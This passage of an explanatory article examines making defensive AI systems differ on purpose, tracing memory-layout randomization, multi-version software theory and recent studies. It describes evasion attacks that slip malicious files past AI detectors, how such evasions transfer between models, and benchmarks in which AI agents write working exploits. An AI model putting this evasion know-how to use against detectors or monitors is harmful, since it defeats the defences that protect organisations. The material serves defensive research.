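# Deliberate diversification of defensive AI through ensembles, randomization and per-deployment variants

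## What is deliberate diversification, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Deliberate diversification of defensive AI means making defensive AI systems differ from one another on purpose. These are AI systems that detect attacks, filter content, or find and fix flaws for a defender. Diversification is meant to address the problem that identical systems fail on the same inputs. If a thousand organisations run the same AI scanner, a malicious file that gets past one organisation's scanner gets past them all.

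Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless, shows how this can happen. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to alter malicious files so that the network classified them as harmless. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice about the flaw, reports that the method worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, while Cylance's own tests found 50%. The notice concludes that an attacker would need little effort in either case. Because the weakness was in the product rather than in any customer's settings, an altered file that worked against one customer would work against every other customer on the same version. Cylance learned of the problem on July 18 and by July 21 had automatically sent all its customers the same patch,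 though CERT could not tell whether it stopped every similar attack.

### What defensive AI does, and why defenders converge

In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, 77% of organisations had adopted AI for cybersecurity. The most common purpose was phishing detection (52%), followed by responding to intrusions and anomalies (46%) and analysing user behaviour (40%). Much of this work is filtering, where a model passes or blocks an email, file or login. Security teams also use AI for alert triage, to decide which warnings need a person's attention. A newer use is flaw finding, in which models search a defender's own code for weaknesses and propose fixes.

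Many of the companies selling these services now draw on the same models. By December 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* listed sixteen security companies that were building on OpenAI's models or testing them. CrowdStrike uses them to triage risks in cloud systems, Elastic to sort alerts, and Sophos to check whether an attacker could exploit a suspected weakness. If a hospital buys from CrowdStrike and a bank buys from Sophos, some of the judgement in both products comes from one family of models, although the products differ because each vendor adds its own data and procedures.

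Defenders have good reasons to converge on the same AI models. Few companies can train a leading model, and a vendor that picks a weaker one for the sake of variety gives its customers a worse product. Free tools also encourage convergence. Google released Magika, a small model that identifies file types, for anyone to use. According to *Magika* (2024), the paper that introduced it, the model runs both in Gmail's attachment scanner and at VirusTotal, a service that checks files people submit. Public appeals can have the same effect. OpenAI's open letter of August 2026, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, urges companies and governments to put capable AI in more defenders' hands and to share tools and verified fixes.

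The result is a monoculture, a population in which most members depend on the same system or on close copies of it. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, use a stricter definition, under which a single algorithm makes all decisions of a given type, and they call the opposite arrangement a polyculture. Defensive AI is not a monoculture in their strict sense, but the looser sense is more useful here because close copies can share weaknesses too. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that this could happen through distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model may pick up the larger one's exploitable defects along with its skills. The same paper also cites a paradox from earlier work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which an algorithm can be better for each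 organisation that adopts it but leave the whole group worse off once everyone has adopted it.

### How one failure becomes everyone's

Defenders share a blind spot when they all miss the same attacks or flaws, which can happen even if they belong to separate organisations. The standards for independent software checking that Ghanem (2026) considers in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cover the checker's technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same model or fine-tune the same base model (train a general model further for their own task). Ghanem argues that such organisations share blind spots however separate they look on an organisation chart.

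Simple arithmetic shows why numbers alone do not cure this. Suppose N monitors each score the same event, each score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two monitors have correlation r. The average of the scores then has error variance

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N).

If r is zero, adding monitors drives the error towards zero. If r is 0.3, ten monitors reduce the variance to 0.37σ², and adding more can never bring it below 0.3σ². *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI monitors that share a foundation model, and concludes that only monitors of a really different kind can remove this lower limit. The result comes from a mathematical model, and the size of r for real defenders has to be measured.

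The errors described so far could be accidental, but an attacker looks for them deliberately. Evasion means altering a malicious input so that a detector accepts it as harmless, as Skylight Cyber did with Cylance's product. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an evasion attack on Magika, which Gmail uses to send attachments to the appropriate specialised scanner. A file that Magika mislabels can therefore go to an unsuitable scanner. The researchers' altered files fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and with Google's permission they got a malicious PDF through Gmail to an account of their own. The public version of Magika had exactly the same parameters as the one Gmail was running. This gave the researchers an unusual advantage, because they could perfect a file in private and expect the same result on the real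 system.

An attacker without an exact copy of the target model can develop evasions on a substitute that the attacker trains or obtains. An evasion transfers if it was built on one model and also succeeds against another. Transfer is certain between identical copies, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues note in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (2021). The degree of transfer varies between models that differ, and diversification is largely an attempt to lower it.

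How low it goes depends on what the attacker knows. An adaptive attacker knows which defense is in use and designs the attack for it. When Nasr and colleagues tested replacements for Gmail's model, they assumed the attacker knew how Google had trained it and lacked only the random choices and secrets used in the training. Security researchers usually make this assumption, and it is sensible because a defense that depends on nobody learning how it works tends not to work for long.

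### Three ways to make defenders differ

An ensemble combines several models' verdicts on the same input by a fixed rule, such as a majority vote or an alarm whenever any one model flags the input. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a related but more elaborate system, codenamed MDASH, which looks for software flaws using more than 100 specialised AI agents running on a panel of models. A leading model handles the difficult reasoning, cheaper distilled models challenge candidate findings in bulk, and a second leading model provides an independent check. A suspected flaw becomes more credible when one agent reports it and another tries and fails to refute it. In May 2026 Microsoft announced that MDASH had helped its researchers find 16 flaws in Windows networking and authentication code, four of them critical.

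Randomization means choosing a model, setting or layout by chance so that an attacker cannot know it in advance. Operating systems already do this when they load a program's parts at unpredictable memory addresses. For AI, *StratDef* (2022) proposes keeping a set of malware detectors and switching between them to make predictions. It favors detectors that differ from one another, since switching achieves little if the same altered file gets past them all. This is also an example of moving-target defense, which means changing a system repeatedly so that what an attacker learns about it goes out of date. Randomization can also happen just once. For example, a vendor could choose a random setting at installation and keep it for years.

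A per-deployment variant is a version of a defender that differs from the versions other organisations run. Zhang and colleagues imagine a company that sells one image-recognition model to many buyers, such as for use in self-driving cars. A malicious buyer can probe the model in their own car thousands of times, looking for an altered road sign that it misreads, and then put that sign where other people's cars will pass. The buyer could not probe a stranger's car so intensively. The researchers therefore propose giving each buyer a copy with differently modified parameters, so a sign that fools the attacker's car is less likely to fool the rest. Google took a related step after the attack on Magika by giving Gmail a private version that scrambles the input with a secret key, so Gmail's model no longer matches the one anybody can download.

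Some designs combine these methods. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to train a small pool of m different models and assign each buyer one at random, so that an attacker and a victim have the same model with probability 1/m. The earlier work they cite trained at most six models, and Zhang and colleagues considered a one-in-six chance of a match too high.

### Two aims that are easy to confuse

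People who recommend diversity in security may want a single defender to miss fewer attacks, or they may want to stop an attack that has beaten one defender from working against all the others. A method can do well at one of these goals without helping with the other.

Suppose there are 1,000 organisations and a detector that misses one in every hundred malicious files. An attacker who owns a copy of the detector tries altered files on it until one gets past it. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that different variants have entirely unrelated blind spots.

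| What the organisations run | Average number of files the attacker must try | Other organisations the successful file then passes |
|---|---|---|
| The same single detector | 100 | all 999 |
| The same ensemble, which misses one file in 1,000 | 1,000 | all 999 |
| A different variant each, every one missing one file in 100 | 100 | about 10 |

The ensemble makes every customer safer against a given file and makes the attacker's search ten times longer. Once the search succeeds, though, the resulting file works on every customer, because they all have the same set of differing models, with the same remaining gaps. Cylance's product is an example, since the CERT Coordination Center notes that it already used an ensemble model.

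With variants, each organisation misses as many files as before, and the attacker finds a first success just as quickly, but a file that gets past one scanner gets past fewer of the others. A hospital's variant therefore helps only against an attacker who has practised on someone else's version, not one who can test files on the hospital's own scanner. Real variants of one model also have more in common than the table assumes, so the true figure in its last row would lie between 10 and 999.

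Randomization doesn't always make deployments differ from one another. If every customer draws from the same pool of five detectors for each file, an evasion that beats one detector gets past any given customer about one time in five, and an evasion that beats all five gets past every customer every time. If each customer's draw is secret and permanent, randomization produces per-deployment variants.

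### Where the idea came from

Concern about everyone depending on one system predates defensive AI. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows was itself a security risk, citing its 94% share of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They wrote that worms such as Nimda and Slammer had spread quickly between machines because the worms "did not have to guess much about the target computers". They called this cascade failure and distinguished it from random breakdowns, a distinction that still matters for AI. Redundancy, meaning spare machines of the same kind, protects against random breakdowns but does little against an attack that can reach every machine with the same weakness. To withstand such an attack, a society needs machines of different kinds, much as farmers plant more than one crop.

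The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, published the report, though it said the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting firm @Stake after the report appeared. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) recounts that Microsoft announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble its code to resist worms and viruses, and that Geer felt vindicated. This gave Geer and his colleagues only part of what they had asked for, because it produced many arrangements of a single operating system when they had also wanted more than one operating system in use. Buyers of defensive AI face much the same choice between different models and variants of one model.

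Hedden and Raghavan warn against condemning algorithmic monoculture on the basis of a quick analogy with crops, and they doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere at once. Their examples come from fields such as hiring and lending. Security differs in an important way, because an attacker can deliberately search for a failure and then reuse it. Their warning is still fair, since the analogy gives a reason to measure how defenders fail but doesn't replace those measurements.

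The term moving-target defense came out of a US government exercise a few years later. In fiscal year 2009 the White House science office and NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, asked technical experts for ways to change computer security fundamentally. NITRD received 238 responses and distilled them into five themes. One theme in its *National Cyber Leap Year Program Development Framework* is headed "Attacks only work once if at all (Moving-Target Defense)". The reasoning was that attackers can plan at leisure against systems that stay the same and spread the cost of developing an attack over many victims, so systems should keep changing to force them to start again for each one. The examples included compilers that randomize the programs they produce and memory layouts that change.

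A summit in Arlington, Virginia, discussed the five themes that August. Route Fifty's *Experts craft blueprint for paradigm shift in cybersecurity* (2009) reported that moving-target methods were meant for both individual high-value systems and very large, national-scale ones, so the proposal covered both of the aims above from the start. The 2011 federal research plan made moving targets one of its main lines of work, according to SoS-VO's *Moving Target Defense*, an overview of the research that followed. The approach was later applied to machine-learning malware detectors, and *StratDef* (2022) was, to its designers' knowledge, the first to do so.

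## Why did randomizing memory layouts and program code work, and where did it fail?

Most computers and phones already use a form of deliberate diversification called address space layout randomization (ASLR). When a program starts, the operating system puts its parts at random places in memory. Microsoft announced ASLR for Windows Vista in 2006. ASLR leaves a program's flaws in place, but it stops many attacks from exploiting them, because those attacks work only if the attacker knows where something is in memory.

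### Why a memory attack needs an address

Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name but never checks the name's length. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, where the program keeps a return address, the location of the instruction to run after its current task. This is called a buffer overflow. An attacker can send an overlong input that replaces the return address with one the attacker chose. When the task finishes, the processor goes to that address and runs the code there.

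The attacker therefore has to know the address of some useful code. Early attackers often put their own code in the input. Once operating systems stopped running code from areas of memory meant for data, attackers redirected programs to code that was already loaded, such as the standard C library that Unix programs share. With either method, an address that works on one machine works on every machine with the same layout. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Address Space Layout Randomization*, give the example of the Slammer worm, which used the same code to infect 75,000 database servers.

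With ASLR, a memory address that works for an attack on one machine is almost certainly wrong on the next. The wrong address sends the processor to a place that holds no suitable code, and the program usually crashes. The crash is disruptive, but it doesn't give the attacker control. Ordinary users see no difference because the program gives the same results wherever its parts are in memory.

### How many guesses the attacker needs

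An attacker who doesn't know the address can guess it. The PaX project, which wrote security patches for Linux, published the first version of ASLR in 2001, when most computers used 32-bit addresses. PaX could vary only 16 of those bits for the area of memory that holds shared libraries. The lowest 12 had to stay fixed because the system allocates memory in fixed-size blocks, and PaX left the top four fixed so that programs could still get large unbroken stretches of memory. The remaining 16 bits allow 2^16 = 65,536 possible placements.

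If the layout stays the same after a wrong guess, the attacker can rule out that placement and try another. The right one is equally likely to come up at any point in the search, so the attacker needs (65,536 + 1)/2, or about 32,768, guesses on average and never more than 65,536. If the system picks a new layout after every guess, the attacker can't rule anything out. Each guess then has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success, so the average rises to 65,536 guesses, and an attacker who makes that many still has a 37% chance of failing every time. Against guessing, re-randomizing after every attempt therefore only doubles the attacker's average work, the same as adding one random bit.

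Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, showed how little protection 16 random bits gave. They attacked the Apache web server on a Linux machine running PaX, after adding a flaw modelled on a real one in an Oracle module. Over ten trials the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216. Older attacks of this type would have had to guess at least 25 random bits, but this one had to guess only the library's 16. The number of random bits in a system is therefore an upper limit on the protection, since an attacker may find a way around some of them.

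Apache made it easy to guess the layout because when a wrong guess crashed a worker process, Apache started another with the same layout. Its default settings also let 150 of these processes run at once. The attack would have taken longer on a server that handled fewer connections. Even so, Shacham and colleagues concluded that the only benefit of this kind of ASLR on 32-bit machines was to slow worms down a little.

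The table shows how quickly the average attack time grows with more random bits. Its last column scales up the 216-second average, assuming the attacker guesses at the same speed as in 2004.

| Random bits | Possible placements | Average guesses, fixed layout | Average guesses, new layout each time | Average time, fixed layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 32,768 | 65,536 | 3.6 minutes |
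| 20 | 1.05 million | 524,000 | 1.05 million | 58 minutes |
| 28 | 268 million | 134 million | 268 million | 10 days |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 550 billion | 1.1 trillion | 115 years |

Shacham and colleagues thought a 32-bit system could offer at most 20 bits of randomness without major changes to how it managed memory. They expected 64-bit machines to offer at least 40 bits, and they ruled out guessing as a threat at that size because somebody would notice the attack. Moving to 64 bits helped far more than changing the layout more often could have.

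But operating systems don't always use the room that 64-bit addresses give them. To improve speed, Linux 5.18, released in 2022, made large files start at coarser boundaries in memory. This cut the randomness in the position of the standard C library from 28 bits to 19, which shortens an attack at the 2004 guessing speed from ten days to half an hour. Other mistakes make guessing almost unnecessary. *Exploiting Linux And PaX ASLR's Weaknesses On 32 And 64 Bit Systems* (2016) lists one that let an attacker get past full ASLR on 64-bit Linux in less than a second. Linux had been loading programs right beside their libraries, so an attacker who found the program's address could also locate the libraries.

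Wrong guesses cause crashes, so a defender could watch for crashes and respond. PaX's developers recommended this, but Shacham and colleagues doubted it would work well. A person could hardly diagnose the problem in 216 seconds. A program that shut the server down automatically would let anyone take a shop offline by crashing it on purpose, at a time when an hour's outage cost Amazon about $180,000. If the program acted only after ten crashes within a minute, the attacker could make nine guesses a minute. If it blocked the source of the guesses, the attacker could send them from thousands of hijacked computers. These objections are much weaker for a 64-bit system with 40 random bits, where an attacker making nine guesses a minute would need more than 100,000 years on average.

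### What a leak gives away

ASLR usually moves a whole region of memory as one block. Two functions in the same library stay the same distance apart wherever the library is loaded, so an attacker who learns the address of one can calculate the address of the other. A single leaked address can therefore reduce a trillion possible locations to one. The leak might come from a second flaw that makes the program reveal part of its memory, from a carelessly written diagnostic message, or from measurements of how long the processor takes to do something.

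Finer-grained randomization limits the damage from a leaked address. A compiler, which turns source code into a program the machine can run, can shuffle the functions inside a library so that an attacker who learns the address of one can't use it to work out the rest. Shacham and colleagues estimated that this would also add 10 to 12 bits of randomness. Changing the layout frequently also helps, because a leaked address soon goes out of date.

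Re-randomizing also helps much more when an attacker can learn a secret piece by piece. For example, suppose an attacker can guess a four-byte secret one byte at a time, learning after each guess whether that byte was right. If the secret stays fixed, each byte takes about 128 guesses on average and the whole secret takes about 514. If the program picks a new secret after every guess, the attacker has to get all four bytes right at once, which takes an average of 4.3 billion guesses. Re-randomizing adds 23 bits of protection in this example instead of one.

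### Varying the program itself

The idea of varying a program's code is older than ASLR. In *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution* (1993), Fred Cohen proposed rewriting programs into different but equivalent forms. A tool could replace instructions with others that have the same effect, reorder steps whose order doesn't matter, and add instructions that do nothing.

Diversity makes living systems more robust, so Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, looked for random changes that would preserve a program's specified behaviour. They showed that reserving a random amount of extra memory each time a function runs could disrupt a simple buffer overflow. In *A way to prevent buffer overflow exploits*, Somayaji (1998) quotes the security researcher Crispin Cowan, who explained that the padding puts the return address at an unknown distance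 from the overflowing memory. The attacker then doesn't know how long the malicious input should be.

Later researchers built such changes into compilers, mostly to stop code-reuse attacks, which string together fragments of code already in the program. *Software Profiling Options and Their Effects on Security Based Diversification* (Murphy, Larsen and colleagues) describes a compiler that inserts garbage instructions. These move the useful fragments and break some of them up, so an attacker can no longer prepare an attack just by studying another copy of the program. They also slow the program down. Murphy and colleagues found that they could avoid much of the slowdown by profiling the program, which means measuring which parts run most often, so that the compiler can add fewer instructions there.

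*SoK* (Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, 2014) surveyed the field and counted more than two dozen papers since 2008. It described diversity as a broad defense because many different attacks depend on precise knowledge of the target. The protection is probabilistic, as in cryptography, where an attacker always has some chance of guessing the key. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) argued that diversifying programs on a massive scale had become practical because cloud computers could generate the variants and the internet could deliver a different one to each customer.

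Few vendors have given customers different variants of a program, partly because identical copies are easier to maintain. A crash report typically lists the addresses where a program failed, but the same address can point to different code in each variant. To trace the fault, the vendor has to know which variant the customer was running, perhaps by storing the random seed that produced it. Small updates are also harder to produce, because a patch that replaces particular bytes in one variant would damage another. Some security tools check that a program file is genuine by comparing it with a known fingerprint, and Shacham and colleagues note that repeatedly rebuilding programs interferes with these checks. ASLR avoids most of these problems because every customer gets the same file and the memory layout is randomized only when the program runs.

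Varying the code could, however, make patches less useful to attackers. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write working exploits for old, flawed programs without their source code. On a set of 20 tasks, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.6 succeeded on 10% when it had only the flawed program and 25% when it also had the patched one, because comparing the two can show where the flaw was. If a vendor shuffled the code at every release, the fix would be one difference among thousands. The experiment didn't test that, and a capable agent might still find the fix.

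AI could also reduce the work of making variants. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) argues that software diversification and other moving-target defenses have spread slowly partly because too few people know enough about compilers and networks. It also argues that systems often have to change within seconds to outpace an attacker, which is too fast for human administrators. It proposes that AI agents generate the variants and schedule the changes. This might remove some of the labour, but the arithmetic above still applies, so rapid change helps against an attacker who is gathering information but does little against one who is guessing blindly.

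### Running variants side by side

Multi-variant execution uses diversity to detect attacks as well as to hinder them. A monitor runs two or more variants of a program at once on the same input. Whenever the variants make a request to the operating system, such as to open a file, the monitor compares their requests. It lets matching requests proceed and passes on a single result, but stops the program if the requests differ.

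Suppose one variant keeps all its code in the lower half of memory and the other keeps it in the upper half. No address points to code in both, so an attacker who sends an address can take over at most one variant, and the other crashes or behaves differently. This holds even if the attacker knows both layouts in full, whereas ordinary ASLR stops working once the attacker learns the layout.

The guarantee covers only the kinds of attack that the variants were designed to respond differently to. Both variants will accept a thief who logs in with a stolen password. Davis, Larsen and colleagues (2016) also found that combining several kinds of diversity can weaken security. They gave examples in which each technique was secure alone under multi-variant execution but the combination was open to attack. Every variant also needs its own computing power, and the monitor has to avoid false alarms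 when variants differ for harmless reasons such as timing.

The comparison is useful because correct variants should agree on every legitimate input. Any real disagreement is therefore a sign of trouble, and the monitor can detect it without having the right answer to check against. With independently written versions of a program, however, disagreement might just mean that one of the programmers made a mistake.

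### Whether exploits written by AI still have to beat ASLR

AI agents can now write working exploits, but standard protections still stop most of them. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, Google's V8 browser engine and the Linux kernel. With the protections off and two hours per flaw, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. Each agent then retried the flaws it had exploited, this time with the protections on. Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

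The drop in successful attacks can't be attributed to ASLR alone, because the researchers switched it on together with other protections. The results for ordinary programs come closest to isolating its effect, since the only other protection was the stack canary, a secret value next to the return address that the program checks for tampering. With both protections on, Mythos Preview's successes on these programs fell from 107 to 25 and GPT-5.5's from 71 to 10. Some of that drop may be chance, because an agent that succeeds once can fail on a second try even when nothing has changed. ASLR did make a difference in one case described in detail. GPT-5.4 had taken over the V8 engine through a long chain of steps. When the researchers restored the protections, ASLR kept it from working out addresses reliably, and other barriers blocked its later steps.

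Wijayadi and colleagues saw an even steeper fall. They rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, using a fuller set of protections that included a setting that lets ASLR move the main program as well as its libraries. Codex then exploited only two of them, though the researchers warn that chance and technical failures also contributed to the drop. One of the two exploits worked out the memory layout from addresses that the program revealed in its own diagnostic messages. The other connected repeatedly until its guess about the layout was correct. Shacham and colleagues had described both weaknesses, leaked addresses and easy guessing, 22 years earlier. In a third case, Codex gave up on a stack canary after finding that the program made a new one for each connection, so it couldn't guess the value byte by byte.

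Randomization hinders the best agents less when they have time to look for a leak. ExploitBench, another test from 2026, replays each exploit on several random memory layouts, so an exploit that relies on one memorised address fails. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview still ran code of its own choice on 21 of 41 flaws in V8.

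Some exploits don't have to beat randomization. When Claude wrote an exploit that gave full remote control of a FreeBSD machine in 2026, Calif's *MAD Bugs* noted that the job was easier because FreeBSD 14 doesn't randomize its kernel's addresses. Other systems randomize only in part. Google Project Zero's *defeating kaslr by doing nothing at all* (2025) described one such gap. On phones and other devices with 64-bit Arm processors, Linux keeps a second view of physical memory at a fixed address, and Google's Pixel phones load the kernel into the same part of physical memory at every start. An attacker can use these two facts to calculate where the kernel's data is, without a leak or a guess.

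The fixed address leaves room for memory that someone might add while the device is running. Project Zero says Linux's developers could have supported this and kept the randomness, but chose not to make the effort. The Linux and Pixel teams both told Project Zero that the behaviour was intended. Project Zero no longer considers kernel ASLR an effective barrier to attackers who already have a foothold on a device, but still considers it important against attacks from outside. In January 2026 the Linux developer Biesheuvel proposed *arm64*, a set of patches to remove the kernel's data from the predictable region.

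This gap affects how to read *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 turned public Linux fixes into exploits for Android devices that hadn't received them yet. It produced 17 working exploits, with a median cost of $321 and a median agent time of 14.3 hours. Android's usual defenses were on, including kernel ASLR, but Shehada and Qian note that attackers could already bypass kernel ASLR on those devices. The result is strong evidence about slow patching, but it provides little evidence about how AI copes with kernel randomization that works.

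Shehada and Qian also asked the agent to adapt each of its 17 exploits to a newer build of the same kernel and then to a neighbouring version of the kernel. It succeeded all 34 times. The median cost was about $12 for a newer build and $33 for a different version, although a few hard cases raised the averages to $65 and $183. Adapting an exploit to a different system used to take attackers days of expert work. The agent did have the source code of each new target, which an attacker facing a secret variant would lack. Differences that attackers can look up are therefore becoming a poor defense, and defenders who diversify their systems have to rely on the differences that stay hidden.

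### Would the same trick work for an AI detector?

Randomizing memory layouts works well when the attack depends on the hidden detail, there are many possibilities, wrong guesses set the attacker back or are noticeable, the secret doesn't leak, and legitimate behaviour stays the same. A 64-bit computer with well-implemented ASLR comes close to meeting all five conditions. An AI detector, such as one that sorts files into malicious and harmless, has trouble meeting each one.

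A buffer overflow of the kind described above fails if the address it contains is wrong, whereas a file that evades a detector doesn't contain any of the detector's parameters. Knowing those parameters helps an attacker find such a file, but the file then works on any detector that makes the same mistake, even one the attacker knows nothing about. This is why evasions can transfer between detectors. Gmail scrambles its inputs with a secret key to try to make the attack itself depend on a hidden detail.

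The number of possibilities is also harder to count for detectors than for memory layouts, because a file that fools one detector may fool many, while an address that is right for one layout is wrong for nearly all the others. If a vendor trained a million detectors from different random starting points, and a file that fooled one got past one in ten of the others, an attacker who picked a target at random would have a 1 in 10 chance of success. That is equivalent to 3.3 bits of randomness however many variants there are, whereas a million equally likely memory layouts would provide about 20 bits. To match even the 16 bits that Shacham and colleagues defeated in under four minutes, the file would have to fail on all but one in 65,536 variants. The attacker may also be able to design a file that fools several variants at once.

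Wrong guesses against a detector carry little risk for the attacker as well. A failed guess at a memory address crashes a program, which shouldn't happen often in normal use. But detectors routinely block malicious files, so a few hundred failed attempts can go unnoticed among the thousands that a large organisation receives anyway. Attackers can also practise in private on a substitute model. Defenders can limit how many files one sender may submit or look for runs of similar files, but an attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts.

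Keeping the secret is harder still for a detector, because attackers can learn from its output. Each verdict reveals a little about where the detector draws the line between malicious and harmless, and a confidence score reveals more. If a small change to a file lowers its score, the attacker can keep that change and look for another, much like someone guessing a secret one byte at a time. Replacing the detector regularly could therefore add much more than one bit of security, but only if the replacement makes different mistakes.

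The greatest difficulty is that randomization has to preserve legitimate behaviour. A vendor can apply an exact counterpart of ASLR to a neural network by shuffling the neurons within each layer, along with their connections. The shuffled network stores its parameters in different places but produces the same output for every input. The number of such arrangements is astronomical and none reduces accuracy, but they give no protection against evasion, because a file that evades one copy evades them all. Evasion exploits a detector's errors, which are part of its behaviour, whereas a memory attack depends on a program's layout, which can change without affecting what the program does.

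Variants of a detector are useful only if they sometimes give different verdicts, and whenever two variants disagree about a file, one of them is wrong. If each is wrong about 1% of files, they can disagree about at most 2%, and two perfect detectors would never disagree. A program, by contrast, can have a trillion layouts and be correct in all of them. Diversifying detectors may still work, because those percentages describe everyday files and an attacker's files are not typical. Two detectors could agree about nearly all ordinary email attachments and still disagree about a file that someone had carefully altered to fool one of them. Whether they do depends on how the detectors were built, and can't be determined from the number of variants.

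## Do separately built defenders fail separately?

The most obvious way to get defenders that make different mistakes is to have different people build them. Engineers have tried this with ordinary software since the 1970s, calling it N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority result. Some safety-critical systems used two versions and treated any disagreement as a warning. In the railway signalling around Gothenburg, Sweden, for example, the lights turned red whenever the two programs gave different results.

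Two detectors' misses are independent if a miss by one gives no information about whether the other will miss too. If each detector misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, an attack gets past both only 1% of the time, and a third such detector would bring that down to 0.1%. Having separate teams build the detectors doesn't guarantee independence, even if the teams never communicate.

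### Why some attacks get past everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why. They were writing about programs, but their model works equally well for detectors. Imagine all the detectors that competent teams might build for a particular job. For any attack x, let t(x) be the proportion of those detectors that would miss it. If a buyer picks two of them at random, each misses x with probability t(x), so both miss it with probability t(x)². Averaging over all the attacks that arrive gives

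P(both miss) = E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t),

where E[t] is the average miss rate and Var(t) is the variance of t, which measures how much the difficulty varies from one attack to another. The first term is what independence would predict. The second can't be negative, so on average a pair does worse than independence predicts unless every attack is equally hard to catch. The teams in this model never copy each other or share a tool. Their detectors fail together because they face the same hard attacks.

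Suppose that 80% of attacks are plain and 20% are disguised, and that each detector misses 2% of the plain ones and 42% of the disguised ones. Each detector's overall miss rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 42% = 10%. Two such detectors both miss 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² = 3.6% of attacks, whereas independence would predict 1%. Nearly all of the attacks that both miss are disguised. If one detector misses an attack, the second has a 36% chance of missing it too.

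Eckhardt and Lee focused mainly on majority voting, which helps even less in this example. Three detectors that vote miss 7.7% of attacks, compared with 10% for one detector and the 2.8% expected if the detectors failed independently. If each detector missed more than half of the disguised attacks, a majority vote would miss those attacks more often than any one detector would. A system can avoid this problem by raising the alarm whenever any detector does, but it then passes on every detector's false alarms.

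A low failure rate doesn't make failures independent. Eckhardt and Lee considered a program that failed on about one input in 5,000. If versions failed independently, a vote among five would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. In their model, it cut the rate by a factor of about 100, and reaching one failure in a billion took 17 versions instead of five. They had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs and chose figures they thought reasonable, so the example shows how large the error from assuming independence could be but doesn't establish its size in practice.

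### Why unlike weaknesses matter more than numbers

The picture improves if the detectors work in different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. An attack that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each method needs its own function, t₁(x) and t₂(x). The formula becomes

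P(both miss) = E[t₁] × E[t₂] + Cov(t₁, t₂),

where the covariance is positive if the two methods tend to struggle with the same attacks and negative if they struggle with different ones. A variance can't be negative but a covariance can, so two unlike detectors can do better than independence.

For example, the detector described above might analyze a program's code, which attackers can scramble. A second detector might run the program and monitor its behavior. Suppose the second detector misses 12% of plain attacks but only 2% of disguised ones. Both detectors miss 10% of attacks overall, so a buyer comparing their overall accuracy would see no difference.

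| | Plain attacks (80%) | Disguised attacks (20%) | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector of the first kind misses | 2% | 42% | 10% |
| One detector of the second kind misses | 12% | 2% | 10% |
| Two of the first kind both miss | 0.04% | 17.6% | 3.6% |
| One of each kind both miss | 0.24% | 0.84% | 0.36% |

The mixed pair misses a tenth as many attacks as the matching pair. If a buyer used four detectors of the first kind, 0.62% of attacks would still get past all four, so the buyer would need a fifth to do better than the mixed pair.

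The mixed pair's advantage grows if attackers disguise more of their attacks. The last column assumes that one attack in five is disguised, but an attacker who notices that disguises work will use them every time. Two detectors of the first kind would then both miss 17.6% of attacks, while the mixed pair would miss 0.84%. These figures are not upper limits, because an attacker might get more attacks through by designing an evasion that works on both kinds of detector.

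Keeping detectors different may take continuing effort. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. Detector vendors could face the same trade-off if they all retrain on the same newly discovered attacks.

Defenders can also use the theory to decide what to measure. Ghanem applies it to an AI model that writes code and another that checks it, and proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the two failed independently. A ratio of 1 means independence. In the table, the ratio is 3.6 for the matching pair and 0.36 for the mixed pair. For a code checker, this means comparing how often it misses flaws that the code-writing model introduced with how often it misses flaws from other sources. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000),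 in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, had already modelled the benefit of combining different ways of finding faults.

### Twenty-seven students and 48 coding agents

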